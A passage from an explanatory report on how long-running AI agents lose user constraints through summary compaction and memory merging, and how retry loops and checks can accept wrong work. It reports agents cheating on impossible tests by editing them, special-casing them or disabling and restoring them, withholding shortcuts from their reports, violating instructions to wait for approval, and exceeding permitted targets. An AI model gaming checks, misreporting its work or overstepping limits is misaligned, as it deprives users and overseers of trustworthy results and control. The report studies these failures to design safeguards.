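Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between dropping a constraint and violating it. Half of the constraints that summaries dropped from the real coding sessions never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of 137 constraints that the summaries had kept (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. On ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction.

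These results are compatible, because Chen's tests always led straight to the forbidden action, while a rule lost during ordinary work may never matter. Instructions to wait for approval resemble Chen's tests because the agent's next step is the one the user told it not to take yet. A message as harmless as "keep going" is enough to make the agent take that step.

### Repeated compaction

A rule that survives the first summary may be lost in a later one. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 configuration files containing developers' standing instructions for their agents and compacted each one five times, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code's own prompt. The share of safety rules remaining was 53 per cent after one round and 10 per cent after five.

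This test was harsh because each round had to halve the text, and the researchers cut off anything beyond the limit. The last version was about 3 per cent as long as the original. In practice, a harness usually combines the old summary and the latest work into a new summary of similar length. So the figures don't predict how fast a real session loses its rules, but they do show that one successful compaction doesn't guarantee that the fifth will also succeed.

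The ProgramBench runs are closer to real use, and the agents lost rules more slowly in them. Summaries were missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of that rise probably comes from the mix of models, since the two GPT models compacted most often and also lost the most rules from the start. But losses also accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one, and once a rule is gone, nothing in the agent's context can restore it unless the user repeats it.

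### What stored memory loses and keeps

Notes that outlast a session are also rewritten when software merges old entries into shorter ones. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on a failure called authority collapse, in which the merged entry keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, a colleague might note that a customer asked about bank transfers, and that nobody should change her refund method until she confirms in writing. After merging, the entry might read "customer prefers bank transfers". An agent that finds this entry has no reason to ask for confirmation.

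Shah and Kathrotia report this failure in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the systems stored each entry with a label recording what that entry authorised.

Memory can also keep too much. In another study they review, memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while stores that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. Last year's note about the customer's card would be a contradicted entry.

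The two kinds of loss can compound when software extracts memories from a session's summary. An error in the summary becomes a stored fact, and later sessions can start from it. Deleting the summary won't remove the error from memory, so each memory entry should record which message or document it came from.

### Keeping the request intact

The worker can protect the instruction about the 300 refunds with a few measures, most of which the harness can automate.

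The harness should save the request and its constraints word for word, outside the summary, in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and add any later message in which the worker changes them. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small language model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a list of constraints, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list retained 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints in their three constructed settings. Compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50. Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint worked far less well, with retention below 40 per cent on the long chats.

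The list needs some supervision. The small model is instructed to skip anything that applies only to the current task, so it might or might not skip "send none until I've checked the list". As Wang and colleagues describe it, the model adds constraints and leaves out duplicates, but it doesn't remove a constraint that the user has lifted. Somebody therefore has to record the worker's approval, or the agent may wait forever.

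Permanent rules belong in the system prompt if the harness leaves that intact. When Chen put a rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. Phrasing a rule as a command also helps. In a test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini recognised every safety rule written as a command, but only 62 per cent of those written as statements of fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin".

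**Comparing the summary with the saved request after each compaction can show what was lost.** A script can check order numbers and amounts, but constraints need a closer reading. Shah and Kathrotia propose using a model to check the summary for each saved constraint, and a fixed rule to block or repair the summary if one is missing. Keyword matching is too lenient. People who reviewed Zerhoudi and colleagues' results found that 28 per cent of the rules that passed an automatic keyword test had become weaker, often because they had lost a qualifier. For example, "Send refunds after checking the list" keeps most of the right words but omits who has to check.

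As another check, Chen and colleagues' system lets the agent continue from the full history while a second model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime. Those steps are independent evidence because the agent took them without seeing the summary. On coding tasks, 88 per cent of compaction errors first showed up within three steps. The method is less suited to a rule that matters only at the end of the job, since the next few steps may not reflect it.

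Verification should cover whether the agent followed its constraints as well as what it produced. The refund service should refuse to send anything until the worker's approval is on record. A similar check would also have stopped the 13 inbox sessions that went wrong despite the reminder. For constraints that no tool can enforce, the reviewer checks the action log against each one on the saved list.

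**Decide which record wins.** The request, the summary, the memory and the shop's database will sometimes disagree, and the agent shouldn't settle this by trusting whichever it read last. The right record depends on the question:

| Question | Record that decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The user's own messages, with the latest one on that point taking priority | The summary omits the instruction to wait, so the agent follows the saved message and waits |
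| What is true now? | The live system | Memory names an old card, so the agent uses the card on the order |
| What has the agent already done? | The logs of the harness and the payment provider | The summary lists refund 181 as unsent, but the provider has a record of it |
| Where should the agent resume? | The summary, once it agrees with the other records | The agent continues with refund 182 |

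A later message overrides an earlier one only if both deal with the same point. A worker who writes "keep going" is asking the agent to continue preparing refunds, which doesn't change any earlier instruction about sending them. If the worker writes "looks good, finish up" after seeing half the list, the agent can't tell from the saved messages whether that approves all 300 refunds, so it should ask before it pays anyone.

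## What repeated attempts do to a check

The loops in Claude Code, Codex and Hermes Agent let an agent try again when its work falls short. Suppose the shop asks an agent to repair the program that matches refunds to orders, and lets it resubmit the program until a check accepts it. If the check sometimes accepts wrong work, more attempts make it more likely that the check will accept a wrong version, even though each rejected version does the shop almost no harm.

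### How likely accepted work is to be right

Let $s$ now stand for the chance that an attempt is right, $t$ for the chance that the check passes right work, and $f$ for the chance that it passes wrong work. An attempt is right and passes with probability $st$, and it is wrong and passes with probability $(1-s)f$. If the attempts are independent and the loop ends at the first pass, then

$$
P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{st}{st + (1-s)f}
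$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. A rejected attempt changes nothing about the next one, so a pass on the twentieth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the check accepts something. If we write $a$ for the bottom of the fraction, the chance that a loop of up to $N$ attempts ends in a false acceptance is

$$
\frac{(1-s)f}{a}\left[1 - (1-a)^N\right]
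$$

The table shows what happens with a check that passes 95 per cent of right work and 5 per cent of wrong work.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Attempts allowed | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 20% | 5 | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 20% | 20 | 82% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
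| 1% | 20 | 11% | 59% | 30% |

If the agent gets one attempt in five right, about 83 per cent of its accepted work is right. If it gets one in a hundred right, only about 16 per cent is, with the same check. For this weaker agent, the chance that the check accepts wrong work is about 5 per cent in a single attempt and about 59 per cent in a loop of up to 20 attempts. For 95 per cent of this agent's accepted work to be right, the check could pass only about one wrong attempt in 2,000.

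### Why a late pass deserves less trust

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined whether a cheap model could match a strong one by trying many times. They collected at least 200 solutions from each model for every problem in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They checked the solutions with the benchmark's own tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted solutions were right. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution converted every number to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

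Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. Often, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would have scored below a stronger model with one attempt.

The share of accepted solutions that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula, because the formula describes a single task and the rise comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Easy tasks pass early and leave the loop, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58 per cent of the tasks were easy, and that the model solved easy tasks in 87 per cent of attempts and the others in 13 per cent. The tests passed all correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that an accepted solution is right about 84 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 58 per cent on the second and 42 per cent on the third.

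Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so a reviewer who doesn't already know its difficulty should trust a pass on a late attempt less than a pass on an early one.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong solution does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When it did ten times as much harm, the best limit was zero for almost every model, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. They ignored the cost of computing, which would only lower these limits. The models are old and the exercises are short, so the exact limits won't carry over to current agents.

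### When the attempts are not independent

An agent often repeats its own mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the same limit on accepted work and measured how far real attempts depart from independence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 maths problems correctly in 27 per cent of attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96 per cent of them. The success rates measured on each problem imply only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same ones.

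The agent that swapped two digits of the order number is an extreme case. If it never rereads the request, $s$ is zero for that job, and anything the check accepts is wrong.

A script that ignores the order number will make the same mistake each time it checks the same work. But if a judge's verdicts vary, an agent can resubmit the same wrong work until the judge accepts it. If the judge passed wrong work 5 per cent of the time and each verdict were independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in 20 attempts would be 64 per cent.

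Using several judges helps less than one might expect. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. When most judges tend to accept the same wrong answer, a majority vote is more likely to accept it than a single judge is. On these problems, voting lowered the share of accepted answers that would be right after many attempts. It didn't on GPQA, a set of science questions, so a team would have to measure the effect on its own work.

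### What feedback changes

Agents usually learn why their work failed, which can make the next attempt better and so raise $s$. Suppose error messages help the agent raise its chance of being right from 20 to 60 per cent by the third attempt. With the check from the table, a pass on that attempt would be right 97 per cent of the time.

The same messages can show the agent what the check tests, which raises $f$ as well. If half of the wrong attempts now pass and the agent is no better at the task than before, only 32 per cent of accepted work is correct. If the agent also becomes three times as likely to do the work correctly, the figure is 74 per cent, still below the 83 per cent for a first attempt. The shop therefore can't tell from a rising pass rate whether the agent is learning to match refunds or to satisfy the tests.

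### When a retry loop is worth having

These objections to retrying don't apply when the check is sound, meaning that it never passes wrong work. For example, if a proof-checking program accepts a mathematical proof, the proof is valid, and a rejected attempt wastes only time. When $f$ is zero in the formula, all accepted work is right. An agent that gets one attempt in five right would then succeed 19 per cent of the time with one attempt and more than 98 per cent of the time with 20.

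*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes perfect, general checks as rare exceptions, since most checks measure a proxy for correctness, so a wrong answer can pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of choosing the best of many attempts nevertheless assume an accurate check.

An imperfect check can be good enough for a short loop. Iyengar proved that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $N$ times the average of $f$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $f$ is the false-acceptance rate. This is relative to a check that accepts the same share of correct work and no incorrect work. If $f$ averages 0.1 per cent, 20 attempts lose at most two percentage points. If it averages 5 per cent, three attempts could lose up to 15.

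Retrying also suits programs better than payments, because a refund request that timed out may still go through.

### Agents that work on the check

An agent can also make wrong work pass a check on purpose, rather than by accident. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests so that no correct program can pass. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In the conflicting version, two tests require different answers to the same question. Agents were told to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. Any pass therefore means the agent took a shortcut, which Zhong and colleagues call cheating.

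Among tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting tasks. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with one faulty test. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote programs that detected the test and returned the expected answer.

The latest comparable measurements vary even more. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with one faulty test, and gave them to seven models in September and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its runs, and the other four models cheated in 65 to 100 per cent.

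A month later, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much worse in another test. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the short problems from ImpossibleBench, and Sonnet cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7 per cent), compared with 2.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. All 39 were one-off tasks. The tasks and instructions differed from those of Ozer and Nti, so a model's clean record on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

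"Cheating" may be too harsh a word for some of these runs. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the specification and the tests conflict, an agent could reasonably conclude that the user wants the tests to pass. The researchers then also told agents that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs with these added instructions, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the problem.

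They don't excuse the agents' reports, though. According to two model judges, the agents had noticed the conflict in 97 per cent of the runs in which they cheated, but clearly explained it to the user in only 30 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a program in a way that broke its specification, then correctly reported that "all five tests pass" without telling the user that the program no longer met the specification.

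Telling an agent that the job ends when its work passes a check may encourage shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents cheated in 30 of 68 runs when their instructions said that work passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 runs without that sentence. A retry loop similarly implies that work will be accepted once it passes.

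Agents also cheat more after seeing a shortcut pass the tests. Vaid showed agents another agent's shortcut that the tests had accepted, then gave them a new problem in the same conversation. The agents cheated on the new problem in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen no such example. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. If a shortcut passes the check, the shop should therefore start the next job in a new session.

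### One model, three estimates

Shortcuts can make it impossible to tell how capable an agent is. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, differing only in how they treated detected cheating:

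| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It counted an attempt as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade.

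Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it suits someone who wants to know what the model achieved under the rules. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It published them under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, and says the review didn't change its conclusions.

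Newer models may behave better. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. That caution seems right, given Sonnet's results on two sets of similar tasks.

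### Keeping a final check back

The shop can let the agent use one set of tests while it works and run a different set after it stops. Ghosh did this by copying the agent's files after its session ended and testing the copy where the agent couldn't reach it.

Suppose a hidden check is as accurate as the visible one and makes independent mistakes. For the agent that gets one attempt in a hundred right, requiring work to pass both checks would raise the share of accepted work that is right from 16 to 78 per cent. The two checks together would wrongly reject about a tenth of right attempts, and somebody has to write the second one. The gain will be much smaller if both checks miss the same faults, which may well happen if the same programmer writes both.

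Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because the agents lost useful feedback. A hidden test also stops being hidden if the agent learns that it failed that test and tries again. When the work fails the final check, a person should review it, or the team should use new tests for the next attempt.

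### Tests the agent cannot edit

Read-only tests have few downsides, and in ImpossibleBench they restored the performance that agents lost when the tests were hidden. They worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by changing tests. They wouldn't have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in Ozer and Nti's experiment, because it changed its own program, not the test file.

Comparing the test files before and after a run can miss edits made during it. Ghosh found three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled an impossible test, ran the suite and then restored the test. The final files were unchanged, and only the log of its actions showed the edit. When a job requires new or corrected tests, the agent can propose them separately for a person to approve.

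### Limiting and counting the attempts

Limiting attempts reduces false acceptances but leaves more work unfinished. In the table, cutting the limit from 20 to 5 reduces the weaker agent's false acceptances from 59 to 22 per cent, but it also reduces the better agent's real successes from 82 to 60 per cent.

To choose a limit, let $B$ be the benefit of accepting right work and $C$ the harm from accepting wrong work. Another attempt is worth making if

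$$
stB > (1-s)fC
$$

If the shop knew $s$ and $s$ never changed, this would give the same answer every time, and there would be no reason to stop after five attempts instead of 50. A limit makes sense because the shop doesn't know $s$, and each rejection suggests that $s$ is low. For a job the agent usually finishes in one or two attempts, a fifth failure is a good reason to call a person.

Limits on attempts do less against deliberate shortcuts, which often come early. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs in Ghosh's tests, the agent took the shortcut before running any tests, and a long series of failures was no more common before cheating than in honest runs. Other results suggest that failure adds some pressure to cheat. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks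 from 33 to 38 per cent. In an unplanned analysis, Ozer and Nti found that three models cheated in 68 per cent of runs without added pressure and in 86 per cent under repeated failure and criticism.

Whatever the limit on attempts, the person who accepts the work should know how many came before the pass, because a report containing only "all tests pass" looks the same whether the agent passed on its first attempt or its nineteenth. The harness should count them, since an agent that resumes from a summary may not remember earlier failures. The count should include restarted sessions and copies of the agent working in parallel, and the record should note any change to the check between attempts. Keeping this record takes almost no effort.

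### An accepted way to say that the task is impossible

An agent that can end its run only by passing a check has a reason to make the check pass, even by cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag the task for a person and stop instead. This cut cheating on the conflicting software tasks from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, probably because some agents gave up on work they could have finished.

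A plain instruction can also reduce cheating. Ghosh added one sentence telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests to make them pass, and the model cheated on 1 of 60 tasks, down from 22 of the same 60 without the sentence. It solved 28 of 30 ordinary tasks with the sentence and 29 without it, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

The shop should also ask what the agent did to pass. In Ghosh's tests, Claude models named the shortcut in all 55 cheating runs when asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of the 52 cheating runs where they weren't asked. Other models disclose less. Ozer and Nti's experiment required agents to submit a report, and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of its 103 cheating runs. An admission is therefore useful, but an agent may have taken a shortcut even if its report doesn't mention one.

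The refund condition already includes such a way out, since it specifies when the agent should stop and report the provider's reply. The shop has to accept that report as a valid end to the job. If a harness responds with another automatic "continue", the agent is back in a loop that ends only when the check passes.
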